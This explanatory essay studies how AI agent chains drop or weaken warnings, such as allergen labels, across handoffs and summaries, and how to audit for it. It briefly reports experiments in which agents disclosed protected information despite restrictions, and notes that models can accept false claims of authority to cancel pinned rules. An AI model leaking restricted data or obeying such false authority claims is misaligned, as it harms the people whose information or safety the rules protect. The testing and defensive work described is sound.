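Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, ran some of the longest chains of language models. They took 450 English passages of 100 to 200 words from news articles, book summaries and film scripts. A model translated each passage into another language and back into English, and repeated this 100 times.

One news story began with a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell on a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. By the fiftieth, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation, and by the hundredth the money had gone to a small car. The number 50,000 stayed the same in every round, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation. A check that searched only for the number would have passed all 100 versions. The meaning of a fee or a dosage could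 change in the same way.

The rate of loss depended heavily on the language. By the researchers' measure, texts lost factual accuracy roughly five times as fast when translated through Thai as through French, possibly because the models had seen less Thai in training. When each round went through both languages, with two models sharing the work, only about 6% of the facts in the text still matched the original after ten rounds, or 30 translations. After 100 rounds the figure was 4%, so the loss did slow in this case, but only because so few accurate facts remained.

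Mixing models had no consistent effect. When a stronger and a weaker model took turns translating through Thai, the result fell between what each achieved alone. Through French, the pair did slightly worse than either model alone. Adding a third model slowed the loss in translation, but when the task was to rephrase English text, the loss was fastest with the mix of three models.

Randomness had a more consistent effect. A setting called temperature controls how freely a model departs from its most probable next word. In a test on 30 news articles translated through French, accuracy at a temperature near zero fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. A model with almost no randomness rewrites the same text the same way each time. Once it produces a version it would leave unchanged, later rounds alter nothing, but whatever the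 first rounds removed is still missing. Belem and colleagues found that low temperature increased distortions of certainty, so it isn't a general solution. Stricter instructions to preserve every detail also slowed the loss.

These results probably exaggerate the danger for today's agents. Mohamed and colleagues used models with seven to nine billion parameters, which were small even then, and few shopping chains will include 100 rounds of translation. The results may also understate the danger, because the accuracy score checks only whether the original supports the facts in the new text. A version that omitted an allergen could still score perfectly.

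### Certainty over five paraphrases

Belem and colleagues used shorter chains and newer models. Each model paraphrased a sentence and then paraphrased its own output, up to five times, and the researchers compared every version with the original.

For scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came with the first paraphrase, but radiology sentences kept changing in later ones. Across the models, the share of radiology sentences that had become more certain grew by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first paraphrase and the fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20% to 40%. The share that had become less certain barely changed, so the errors accumulated in one direction.

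Even here, changes accumulated more slowly than the simple formula predicts. If each paraphrase had independently made 20% of the unchanged sentences more certain, 67% would have changed after five paraphrases, but only 40% did. Some sentences were probably much easier to distort than others, as in the mixed case above, although later paraphrases may also have reversed some changes.

Belem and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of text differ partly because the radiology material had more expressions of uncertainty, 4.84 per 100 words compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. A sentence such as "this could possibly suggest early disease" can lose its hedges one at a time over several paraphrases, while a sentence with a single "may" has no more hedges to lose once that word is gone. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, carefully qualified warnings,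 such as statements about the limits of a drug trial, are most at risk in a long chain, and a flat "Contains: almonds" is less at risk.

### Partial recall over three handoffs

Wang and colleagues passed their privacy restrictions through three handoffs in 12 of their scenarios. Each later agent saw only what the previous one had produced. Agents received the previous text in full in one version and recalled only part of it from memory in the other.

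When the agents received everything, the survival score for restrictions fell modestly between the first and third handoffs, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no change. With partial recall, the score fell by 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% confidence intervals were wide (0.17 to 0.60 and 0.09 to 0.50), but both excluded zero.

Little was lost under full replay, perhaps because the first handoff had already compressed the text and the second agent had little reason to shorten it further. Partial recall removes material again at every step, and an agent can easily fail to retrieve a restriction stored apart from the fact it governs. Many shopping agents search their memory this way. An agent that looks up "almond butter price" may retrieve the $12.99 but not the allergens.

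The researchers also counted how often the final agent disclosed the protected information. This number did not rise steadily along the chain, because some later handoffs had dropped the secret along with its restriction. Similarly, a lost warning matters only if the product is still under consideration. If the shopping agent removes the almond butter from its shortlist, losing the allergen warning does no harm.

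### Summaries of summaries

A handoff usually changes several things at once. A new agent takes over, the text gets shorter, and the new text is based on an earlier rewrite. Liu (2026) measured these effects separately in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*. Liu built 56 small text-based games with hidden rules, such as how to set two dials before pressing a button. A 300-character note can hold all the rules of a game. Agents nearly always won when the designer gave them such a note and nearly always lost when they received nothing.

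Liu then compared four ways of playing eight rounds of the same game. The scores below are for GPT-6.1 Sol in the last four rounds, on the ten games where it lost most through ordinary notes:

| Who plays | What carries over from earlier rounds | Mean score (0–5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | Its whole history | 4.24 |
| A new agent each round | The full record of all earlier rounds | 4.29 |
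| A new agent each round | A 300-character note, written with the full record in view | 3.47 |
| A new agent each round | A 300-character note, written from the previous note and the latest round | 1.65 |

Changing the agent did not lower the score. Compressing the record once lowered it by 0.82 points, and compressing it repeatedly lowered it by another 1.82, or 70% of the total loss. Repeated compression accounted for 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, each on its own ten worst games. Choosing the worst games probably overstates the usual effect. Over all 56 games, notes written from the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that GPT-6.1 Sol lost.

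Telling the agents to write better notes hardly helped. On the same ten games, asking them to revise the inherited note raised the score only from 1.65 to 1.98, and asking them to list what they had confirmed, ruled out or left open lowered it slightly. Increasing the note limit to 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, probably because longer notes had room for observations that no agent had yet understood.

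This last point limits what the study implies for warnings. Liu's agents had to work out the rules over several rounds, whereas the almond butter's label states the allergens outright. In the 13 games that GPT-6.1 Sol could solve within two rounds, repeated notes lowered scores by just 0.03 points. A message that is clear from the start and obviously useful to the next agent may stay almost intact through many summaries. The allergen warning is clear, but it doesn't look useful to an agent that hasn't been told about the child.

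A warning does resemble Liu's harder games if its importance becomes clear only later. Suppose the buyer mentions the milk allergy after the shopping agent has summarized its notes on forty products. An agent with the original listings could search them for "milk", but one with only the summary would have to rely on an earlier agent's guess about which details would matter, made before the buyer mentioned the allergy.

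Liu also graded the notes fact by fact, which allows a check on the arithmetic. With GPT-6.1 Sol, 89% of the facts that one note stated correctly were still correct in the next, and 14% of the missing facts appeared in the next note. If p is the share of facts that a note states correctly, the share in the following note is roughly

p′ = 0.89p + 0.14(1 − p)

The calculated share settles at 0.14 / (0.11 + 0.14), or 56%, wherever it starts. In the experiment, the share rose from 30% after the first round to 50% by the fifth, then stayed there. It levelled off because new discoveries balanced the losses. The agents could make discoveries because each played the game for a round.

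After the first relay, no agent in the almond butter's chain sees the label. If agents have nothing from which to rediscover a fact, the 0.14 becomes zero and the share that survives n relays is 0.89ⁿ. That share would be 31% after ten relays and would keep falling. The 89% comes from game rules, so the exact figures aren't a literal forecast, but the difference between the two curves comes entirely from access to the source.

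### When losses compound

Losses compound when each relay makes a new cut and no agent can return to the original. Liu's experiment provides the best evidence for the second condition, because writers in both kinds of chain had the same 300-character limit and differed only in what they could read. Partial recall is the clearest case of repeated cutting, though Wang and colleagues tested it in only 12 scenarios. Tighter word limits at later relays should have a similar effect, but this is an inference from the single-summary results and the arithmetic, because none of these chain experiments tightened the limit step by step. Later relays also caused further losses when the temperature was high, the language was poorly supported or the text was densely hedged.

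Losses level off when later agents receive the full previous text and have no reason to shorten it. They also level off when the most easily lost material is already gone, which is easy to mistake for the first case if a test begins partway along the chain.

The almond butter's chain has most of the conditions that make losses worse. The space for each product shrinks from a full listing to a catalogue record and then to one line among several, and nothing in the example lets a later agent check the label. A shorter chain would have kept the mention of tree nuts, but not the mention of milk, which the first relay removed.

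## Measuring whether warnings survive in a given system

Published loss rates are a poor guide to any particular chain of agents, because they varied with the model, the word limit and even the memory software around the model. A merchant, platform or regulator who wants to know whether warnings survive in one system has to test that system. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect source items and record every warning attached to them.
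2. Split each warning into elements.
3. Run the items through the real chain.
4. Save every handoff.
5. Score each element in each handoff.
6. Find the relay where each missing element disappeared.

### Preparing the items and running the chain

The source items should be real listings, drug labels or loan offers, in the form the chain normally receives. The set should include long and short texts, unqualified and hedged warnings, and warnings at the start, middle and end. It should also include some items with no warning, because otherwise a chain that added "may contain nuts" to every product could get a perfect score on nut warnings.

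A tester could also copy the almond butter listing, change only "milk" to "sesame", and compare the chain's outputs for the two listings. If they are the same, the chain isn't carrying that part of the warning. This comparison also exposes lucky guesses. A model may have learned that factories handling almonds often handle peanuts, so a mention of peanuts doesn't prove that the label got through.

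The tester then writes each element as a statement that a text either supports or doesn't. The almond butter needs four statements: it contains tree nuts, and it may contain traces of peanuts, of milk and of soy. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) similarly scored the parts of workflow restrictions separately, because a handoff can drop one part or turn an order to stop into a caveat. The list should also include a few ordinary product facts, such as "unsweetened", to show whether the chain loses warnings in particular or product information in general.

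The agents should run with the same models, instructions, word limits and software that customers get. The workload should also be realistic, because a shopping agent might keep the allergen information when it summarizes one jar but drop it when it compares forty.

Each item needs more than one run, because a model can respond differently to the same input. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested how consistently the small model Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature for each request. A single run matched the majority result for 92.5% of the requests, and the majority of three runs matched it for about 95%. These figures for refusals don't carry over to summarizing, but tests of summaries also need repeated runs.

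*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) records the step number, which agent acted, and the agent's input and output for each step. A test of warnings should also record the model version and the word limit. Summaries that an agent writes for itself during compaction also count as handoffs. If another company runs the catalogue, the merchant can't save that company's internal steps but can still compare the listing it sent with the record that came back.

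### Finding the relay that failed

With the handoffs saved, the almond butter's results fit in a small table:

| Statement | Catalogue record | Shopping agent's line | Assistant's message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsweetened (product fact) | Present | Present | Present |
| Tree nuts are an ingredient | Present | Present | Missing, apart from the product's name |
| Possible traces of peanuts | Missing | Missing | Missing |
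| Possible traces of milk | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Possible traces of soy | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The first "Missing" cell in each row shows which agent lost the element. Every agent kept the product fact, so their outputs had room for some details.

Finding the cause of a failure among several agents is usually much harder. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study in which Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best automatic method named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the fact that many logs don't preserve how information flowed between agents. Lost warnings should be easier to trace if the tester has a record of every handoff, because the tester knows exactly what to look for.

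A chain can sometimes still recover after the first relay that omits the element. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* defines the failure step as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. For the milk warning, that step is the catalogue agent's record, because no later agent can see the listing. If the shopping agent had a link to the listing, the decisive failure would be that no later agent opened it.

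An early loss can also hide weaknesses further along. The shopping agent never received the word "milk", so the run doesn't show whether it would have dropped it. To test that agent, the tester can put the word back into the catalogue record and rerun the rest of the chain, much as Chen restored a missing rule to a summary. If the shopping agent then drops the word too, repairing the catalogue won't be enough. For the same reason, a relay's loss rate should count only the warnings that reached it intact.

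### Why the final answer can mislead

Checking only the message the buyer sees takes much less work, but it can miss most of the losses. Suppose the catalogue agent strips the warnings from 40 of 100 jars, and the shopping agent then recommends 20 jars, 8 of which have lost their warnings. The loss rate is 40% both in the catalogue and among the recommended jars. But a tester who checked only the final messages would find 8 jars without warnings and might report that 8% of the 100 had lost them. The other 32 jars without warnings caused no harm only because the shopping agent didn't recommend them, and it could recommend them to the next buyer.

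Wang and colleagues ran into the same problem in their three-handoff test, where leaks sometimes became rarer only because a later handoff had dropped the secret too. In the game experiments described earlier, Liu also found that task completion rates understated how much the handoffs had lost.

In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided the facts of a medical case or a disaster among several agents, added some false information, and had the agents build a shared account and answer a question. They scored the answer and the account separately. Averaged over 21 combinations of model and setting, the agents scored 64.7% on the questions but 43.1% on the accounts, partly because many questions didn't depend on the facts the agents had wrong. When the researchers used accounts that still contained errors to write broader clinical plans, 43% of the plans conflicted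 with those based on the correct facts.

These percentages measure false information rather than missing warnings, so they don't predict how many allergen warnings a catalogue will lose. They do show that a system can answer one question correctly from a record that will fail on a later one. An audit should therefore report both the share of elements that survive each handoff and the share of recommended products that reach the buyer without their full warnings.

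### What faithfulness measures check

Reading thousands of handoffs takes people a long time, so researchers have developed automatic measures of faithfulness, meaning how true a summary is to its source. Three approaches are common:

- Entailment: a model judges whether one text follows from another.
- Question answering: a program writes questions based on one text, answers them from the other, and compares the answers.
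- Claim checking: a program splits one text into single claims and checks each against the other.

Each approach can run in either direction, and the direction matters more here than the approach. The usual direction is to start from the summary and check whether the source supports it. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) note that well-known measures such as FactCC, QAFactEval and AlignScore mainly work this way. These measures are good at catching invented facts but miss omitted ones, which aren't in the summary to be checked. For example, "Contains tree nuts; shared facility" passes because the label supports every word.

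For warnings, the check has to start from the list of required elements and ask whether the summary supports each one. With question answering, for example, the tester would base a question on the label ("Which allergens might be present as traces?") and try to answer it from the catalogue record. Running both checks on four versions of the almond butter warning gives different results:

| Text in the handoff | Does the label support it? | Does it support every required element? |
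| --- | --- | --- |
| "Contains almonds. Made in a facility that also processes peanuts, milk and soy." | Yes | Yes |
| "Contains tree nuts; shared facility" | Yes | No: it doesn't name peanuts, milk or soy |
| "May contain traces of nuts" | Arguably yes | No: it weakens the first element and omits the rest |
| "Contains almonds, peanuts, milk and soy" | No: three of these are only possible traces | Yes, though it overstates three of them |

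The third row shows that the usual check can miss weakened warnings as well as omitted ones. If a jar contains nuts, it's hard to call "may contain traces of nuts" unsupported, even though it could mislead a buyer. The usual check is still worth running because, as the fourth row shows, it catches exaggerated and invented warnings, which the check in the other direction misses.

A hedge needs its own statement on the list. If a tester lists only "the drug may help some patients", the output "the drug helps patients" could seem to cover it, and the tester could miss the lost hedge. Adding the statement "It is uncertain whether the drug helps" lets the tester detect the change.

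### How well current methods find omissions

AI summaries can contain far more omissions than invented statements. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI summaries of patients' charts in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements. The gap was smaller in another study it cites, where 47% of GPT-4's emergency department summaries had omissions and 42% had invented statements.

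*AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models were bad at identifying what was missing from a document, especially when little was missing. That is usually the case with warnings, where the only error may be one missing word. Marking the gaps with placeholders helped a great deal. Newer models may do better, but there is no reason to ask them "Is anything missing?" when a tester who knows what the label says can ask "Does this text say that the product may contain milk?"

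Even a check in the right direction can be weak. Karkehabadi and colleagues built 80 pairs of summaries from records of meetings. One summary in each pair included a chosen fact, and the other left it out. Of the 80 facts, 24 were qualifications, the type closest to a warning. The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a summary with the omission as more suspicious than one without it, so that 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

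| Method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Search for the fact's exact words | 0.512 |
| Ask a language model eight times whether the summary omits something | 0.552 |
| Ask an entailment model whether the summary supports the fact | 0.640 |
| COVERAGE-TRACE, with four different models | 0.764 to 0.825 |

COVERAGE-TRACE changes a fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. A large drop suggests that the summary contains that fact. The method is not ready for certifying warnings, because it reacts to wording as well as meaning. When the researchers subtracted the effect of harmless rewording, the scores fell to between 0.591 and 0.624.

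The comparison used a small entailment model and a small language model, and a current LLM judge might do far better than either. The results are a reason to validate any judge before relying on it, but they don't show that judges can't detect whether a warning has survived.

OmitEHR addresses how to decide what a summary should have included, a problem that a tester of mandated warnings can mostly avoid. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes doctors would put in their summaries. An LLM judge then checked whether an AI summary covered the 100 highest-ranked sentences. In 25 admissions, this method found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two clinicians considered meaningful, compared with 3.3 when a language model did the ranking.

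Using past practice to learn which warnings are important would be risky. Doctors in the recordings discussed earlier often left out side effects, and a detector trained on their habits might learn to treat side effects as unimportant. The list of mandated and safety warnings is a better guide to what the summary should include.

### How far people and judges agree

An LLM judge is usually validated against human labels, so it matters how reliable those labels are. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's κ or Krippendorff's α, which both equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The comparisons below used different texts and scales, so only the large differences mean much:

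| Question | Who was compared | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of two texts sounds more certain? (Belem and colleagues) | People with each other | α ≈ 0.25 |
| Does the output still reveal a secret after redaction? (Wang and colleagues) | People with each other | κ = 0.39 |
| Does a doctor's summary reflect this sentence? (Lin and colleagues) | Two clinicians with each other | κ = 0.65 |
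| The same question | LLM judge with each clinician | κ = 0.41 and 0.45 |
| Did this caveat or fact survive the handoff? (Wang and colleagues) | LLM judge with people | κ = 0.74 |
| Is this single fact in the text? (Wan and colleagues) | LLM judge with people | κ = 0.84 |

Readers agree most about whether something specific is present, such as the word "milk". They agree less about certainty, which is a matter of degree, and differ on whether "suggests" is weaker than "may". Belem and colleagues found that their judge's correlation with the average volunteer opinion was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical volunteer, which is a low baseline.

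The high figure for survival labels also warrants some caution. Two of the study's authors supplied the human labels, though they didn't know which condition each text came from. Wang and colleagues didn't report how well the human labelers agreed with each other on survival.

A tester can often check whether a warning has been weakened by asking whether the text makes a specific statement. If a label lists nuts as an ingredient and the system's version says "may contain traces of nuts", the tester can ask whether that version says nuts are an ingredient, rather than whether it sounds weaker. When strength can't be checked this way, as with many medical hedges, several people should grade each pair of texts, and the report should show how much they disagreed.

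Clear instructions help settle borderline cases before grading starts. Wang and colleagues told their judge to mark "use discretion" as weakened if the source had a specific prohibition, and to mark a contradicted caveat as absent. For allergens, the instructions should specify that "shared facility" doesn't count as naming milk, and that "milk-free" is a contradiction, not a mention of milk.

Asking several narrow questions can also improve a judge. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-235B judge whether answers in German, French, Spanish and Hindi were faithful to their sources. Its score, the average of its accuracy on faithful answers and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, rose from 76.7% when it gave a single verdict to 81.6% when it graded narrower questions and a small program combined the grades. On news summaries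 in eight languages, the second method averaged 74.9%, ranging from 64.7% in Amharic to 85.5% in Spanish. A judge validated in English therefore needs checking again before it grades warnings in another language.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose the judge reports that 8% of warnings were lost. A comparison with human labels shows that it catches 90% of real losses and correctly passes 97% of intact warnings, so it wrongly flags the other 3%. If L is the true loss rate, the reported rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

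0.08 = 0.90 × L + 0.03 × (1 − L)

Solving for L gives

L = (0.08 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) ≈ 0.057

About 57 of 1,000 warnings were lost, a true loss rate of about 5.7%. The judge flagged 52 of the lost warnings and 28 of the 943 intact ones, so about a third of its 80 flags were false alarms. A small false-alarm rate has a large effect because nearly all the warnings are intact.

Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about both the judge and the test results.

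The interval can be wide. If the 90% and 97% come from human labels on 100 lost and 100 intact warnings, and the test covers 1,000 warnings, their formula gives a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 9.4%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. If people label 1,000 intact warnings instead of 100 and find the same rate, the interval narrows to between 3.6% and 8.2%. Labelling more lost warnings would narrow it much less in this example.

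A system may lose warnings too rarely to supply 100 real examples, so a tester can create some by deleting elements of the warning from good summaries. These edits should resemble real losses, including vague replacements such as "shared facility", or the test will overstate the judge's accuracy.

Correcting for a judge's error rates can mislead a tester who is comparing two systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's accuracy may depend on which model wrote the text. In a case study using biology exam questions, applying the same judge error rates to two models made the more accurate one appear worse, with high apparent confidence.

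The same could happen with warnings. Suppose two catalogue agents each lose 5.7% of them, but the judge wrongly flags 3% of the first agent's intact warnings as lost and 8% of the second's, because the second paraphrases more freely. The judge would report a loss rate of 12.7% for the second agent. Correcting that figure with the first agent's error rates would give 11.2%, nearly double the true rate. The tester should therefore have people label a sample from each system. If the judge can barely tell lost warnings from intact ones, no formula can reliably correct the results, and people should grade the test instead.

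### How many trials a claim needs

A test with no failures doesn't prove that a system never fails. If a chain preserves 99% of warnings, the chance of seeing no loss in n independent trials is 0.99ⁿ. To claim at least 99% survival with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The tester needs 299 trials without a failure, a figure that Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* also gives for pass-fail tests in general. Darby (2010), in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability*, gives an equivalent formula and shows that fewer trials are enough when testers draw items from a small population without putting them back. The number rises quickly for stronger claims:

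| Claimed survival, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures |
| --- | --- |
| At least 95% | 59 |
| At least 99% | 299 |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 |

The rule of three gives a quick estimate. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug side effects, if none of n patients has a given side effect, the upper limit on its risk is about 3/n. For 299 trials with no failures, the limit is about 1%.

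Small tests often miss rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model which produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of passing a 313-prompt safety test without a failure. For a severe allergen, even 99% survival may not be enough, because a catalogue with a million allergen warnings could still lose 10,000.

If one trial fails, the tester can't discard it and carry on to 299. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials to support the same claim. The tester should choose the plan before starting, because adding trials until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation.

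The trials also have to be independent. Running one jar 299 times shows how reliably the chain handles that jar, but gives little evidence about the rest of the catalogue. A tester also shouldn't count peanuts, milk and soy in one sentence as three trials, since an agent often keeps or cuts the whole sentence. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by using the handoff, not the individual caveat, as the unit for estimating uncertainty. For a claim about a catalogue, the simplest approach is to draw 299 different listings at random, run each through the whole chain, and count a trial as failed if any element is missing or weaker. Deliberately difficult listings are useful for finding faults, but their results belong in a separate table.

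Judge errors also affect this calculation. People can recheck every flag and remove the false alarms, but they won't see the losses the judge missed. If the judge catches only 90% of losses, the tester needs 332 trials with no confirmed loss instead of 299, and more if the 90% is uncertain.

### Why results must be split

An overall survival rate can be high even when many warnings of one type are lost. Suppose a test includes 900 choking warnings, which all survive, and 100 allergen warnings, of which 20 are lost. The chain preserved 98% of warnings overall but only 80% of allergen warnings. The same agents would have a different overall rate on a catalogue with a different mix of products.

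Wang and colleagues' results varied by subject as well as by type of caveat. In 25-word notes, survival scores with GPT-5-mini ranged from 0.43 for project management to 0.88 for HR. With DeepSeek they ranged from 0.23 for legal compliance to 0.82 for scheduling. Each subject had only four to six scenarios, so the exact scores are unreliable, but the two models were weakest in different subjects. A company that switched models could improve survival in one subject and reduce it in another without changing its average much.

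Results need to be split by at least warning type, model and length limit, because each substantially changed survival in earlier experiments. Splitting takes many more trials. If 299 trials are divided equally among five types of warning, each type gets about 60, which is enough to claim only 95% survival for that type, even with no failures. Testing four types of warning at three length limits with one model creates 12 groups, and claiming 99% survival for each group takes a total of 3,588 trials with no failures.

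However, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) points out that separate 95% confidence limits don't give 95% confidence in all of them together, because each has its own chance of being wrong. The simplest remedy, a Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the 12 groups. Each group then needs 546 trials, for a total of 6,552.

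Few companies will want to do that for every product line. They can reserve the largest samples for hazards that could kill someone and accept weaker evidence for routine notices, as long as they report the number of trials beside each rate. A modest claim such as "No losses in 60 listings with milk warnings, using this model and a 40-word limit" is more useful to a buyer's safety team than "98% of warnings preserved".

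## Carrying the warning separately from the summary

Suppose a test shows that a chain loses its milk warnings at the catalogue agent. The company running that agent can ask it to summarize more carefully, or can send the warnings separately from the summary. The second approach did much better in experiments, though these tested privacy restrictions and company rules rather than product warnings.

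### Asking the model to take more care

The easiest fix is to add a sentence to the agent's instructions, such as "Keep every warning at its original strength." Belem and colleagues tried different prompts in their rewriting experiments. Averaged over five models, the share of paraphrased scientific findings with any change in certainty fell from 50.6% to about 40%, and the share for news rewrites fell from 64.3% to about 42%. The prompts therefore removed only roughly a fifth of the distortions in paraphrases and a third of those in news rewrites.

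Wang and colleagues had models write handoff notes without a hard word limit and told them to keep the restrictions. DeepSeek-R1-32B's survival score rose from 0.78 to 0.95. GPT-5-mini already kept nearly everything, and its score went from 0.98 to 0.96. The instruction seems to help a model that would otherwise drop restrictions, at least when the notes have enough space. Under tight word limits, as described earlier, more forceful instructions didn't reliably help DeepSeek.

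A better note also doesn't guarantee that the agent reading it will behave better. In a separate test that relied on prompts alone, the next agent disclosed protected information in 58 of 288 cases with GPT-5-mini and 42 of 288 with DeepSeek. The agents completed their tasks nearly every time, so a company that measured only task success would not have noticed the disclosures.

An instruction to keep warnings is easy to add, so there is little reason to leave it out. But it is too unreliable to be the only protection against a hazard that could kill someone.

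### Making the warning explicit

In the wording test described earlier, "Do not disclose X" protected information far better than "Use discretion". The gap widens when paraphrased disclosures also count. GPT-5-mini's disclosures then rise from 35 to 44 of 48 after "Use discretion" but stay at 2 after "Do not disclose X".

Merchants can use this in voluntary statements by naming each allergen instead of writing "may contain allergens". Where the law fixes the text, they can only add an explanation.

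Passing on the merchant's full text doesn't ensure that an agent will act on the warning in it. Wang and colleagues also gave a single agent the original conversation, including the full restriction, with no handoff. GPT-5-mini disclosed the information in 20 of 48 cases and DeepSeek in 11. When the agents instead received a prepared handoff that paired the information with an explicit restriction, the counts were 2 and 1. The researchers attribute the difference to how the restriction was presented. An explicit warning still has to survive every summary before its wording can help.

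### Pinning the warning inside one agent

Pinning keeps a text out of summarization and reinserts it unchanged after each summary. In Chen's version, the agent's software copies a rule into a protected store, puts it back after every compaction, and checks that it is still in force.

A single compaction had led to violations in 30% of sessions, but there were none on any of the seven models when the rule was pinned. A larger run on five of the models also had none, with a 95% upper limit of 1.4% on the violation rate. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of the history a production system has typically built up when it compacts.

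Chen also tested whether pinning made agents too cautious, using requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague inside the company or buying something under the spending limit. Agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of these requests, compared with 90% for agents that only had the rule in their conversation. Adding 15 irrelevant rules to the pinned text caused no violations, which is encouraging for an agent that must carry warnings for many products.

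Warnings need this protection partly because of how they reach the agent. When Chen put the same rule in the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions, compaction had no effect on violations. When the rule arrived as tool output, compaction raised violations by 33 percentage points. A shopping agent normally gets product listings from a tool, and merchants can't write into its system message. Long sessions add to the risk, since violations in another test without pinning reached 78% after four compactions.

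Chen reports two main limits of pinning. It requires a rule that the software can extract and quote, so it can't protect an expectation that nobody wrote down. Mandated warnings meet this requirement well. Pinning also doesn't stop a model from accepting a false claim of authority to cancel the rule, because the model receives both the rule and the claim as text.

Shopping raises practical problems that the experiment didn't cover. A pinned warning has to name its product, or after the first compaction it will show only that some of the products involve nuts or milk. Warnings also take up more space as the number of products grows. Forty warnings of 47 tokens each would take 1,880 tokens, nearly a fifth of a 10,000-token history. An agent could pin only the warnings for its shortlist and keep the other listings where it can reread them.

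The larger problem is that pinning works only inside one agent's software. The shopping agent can pin only what the catalogue sent it, which no longer includes the word "milk". To protect a warning as it passes between them, companies need a format that all of them can read.

### Typed fields and who fills them

A typed field is a labelled slot in structured data that software can read and act on without interpreting prose. Wang and colleagues tested one that listed, for each fact in a handoff, the people allowed to receive it. With human-made labels in the field, the next agent disclosed protected information in none of 48 cases with either GPT-5-mini or DeepSeek, and in 4 of 48 with Qwen3-32B.

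The researchers then introduced errors into the labels:

| Error in the labels | GPT-5-mini, disclosures out of 48 | DeepSeek-R1-32B, disclosures out of 48 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 5% wrong | 2 | 3 |
| 10% wrong | 4 | 4 |
| 20% wrong | 9 | 9 |
| 30% wrong | 11 | 15 |
| Meaning reversed | 44 | 38 |

The disclosure rate stayed close to the error rate. With 20% of the labels wrong, 19% of the outputs disclosed something. The test used only 12 scenarios, so the match is rough, but it suggests that a typed field is about as reliable as whoever fills it in. Errors also interfered with legitimate work. At a 30% error rate, the agents' task success fell from 100% to 91% with GPT-5-mini and 87% with DeepSeek.

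Letting the summarizing model fill in the fields worked much less well. In the notes without a hard word limit, models completed a form with separate slots for facts, restrictions and background. GPT-5-mini's survival score was 0.94 with the form and 0.98 with ordinary prose. DeepSeek scored 0.83 with the form and 0.78 with prose, but 0.95 when simply told to keep the restrictions. The model still decides what goes into the form, and the earlier losses occurred at that step.

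The best time to fill in a product's warning field is therefore when the merchant creates the listing, before any model has rewritten it. The evidence for this is indirect, because Wang and colleagues measured whether a field stops an agent from revealing something, while a warning field has to make an agent show something.

### The almond butter as a structured message

Shopping software has had a shared format for this since March 17, 2026, when the maintainers of the Universal Commerce Protocol accepted igrigorik's change. It lets a merchant mark a warning as a "disclosure", which brings strict display rules with it. The examples in the current specification carry the version date August 25, 2026, and one of them is an allergen warning for nut butter. Adapted to the jar, its message looks like this:

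| Field | Value for the jar | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `type` | `warning` | Distinguishes it from errors and general information |
| `code` | `allergens` | Gives the category, so that software can sort warnings |
| `path` | `$.line_items[0]` | Points to the item concerned, here the first in the order (counting starts at zero) |
| `content` | The label's two sentences | The text for the buyer |
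| `content_type` | `markdown` | Allows formatting, such as bold for "Contains: tree nuts" |
| `presentation` | `disclosure` | Triggers the strict display rules |
| `image_url` | The address of a tree-nut symbol | Supplies the picture |
| `url` | The address of the merchant's allergen page | Lets the buyer read more |

The allergen warning is sent alongside the product's title and description, so the catalogue agent could still shorten the description to "Stone-ground almond butter, unsweetened" and pass on the warning intact.

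The display rules apply to the platform, meaning the company whose app or agent the buyer is using. For a disclosure, the platform must:

- display the content to the buyer;
- place it near the item that `path` identifies;
- not hide it, collapse it or let it disappear automatically;
- show the image, if there is one;
- send the buyer to the merchant's own pages, through a link called `continue_url`, if it can't do all this.

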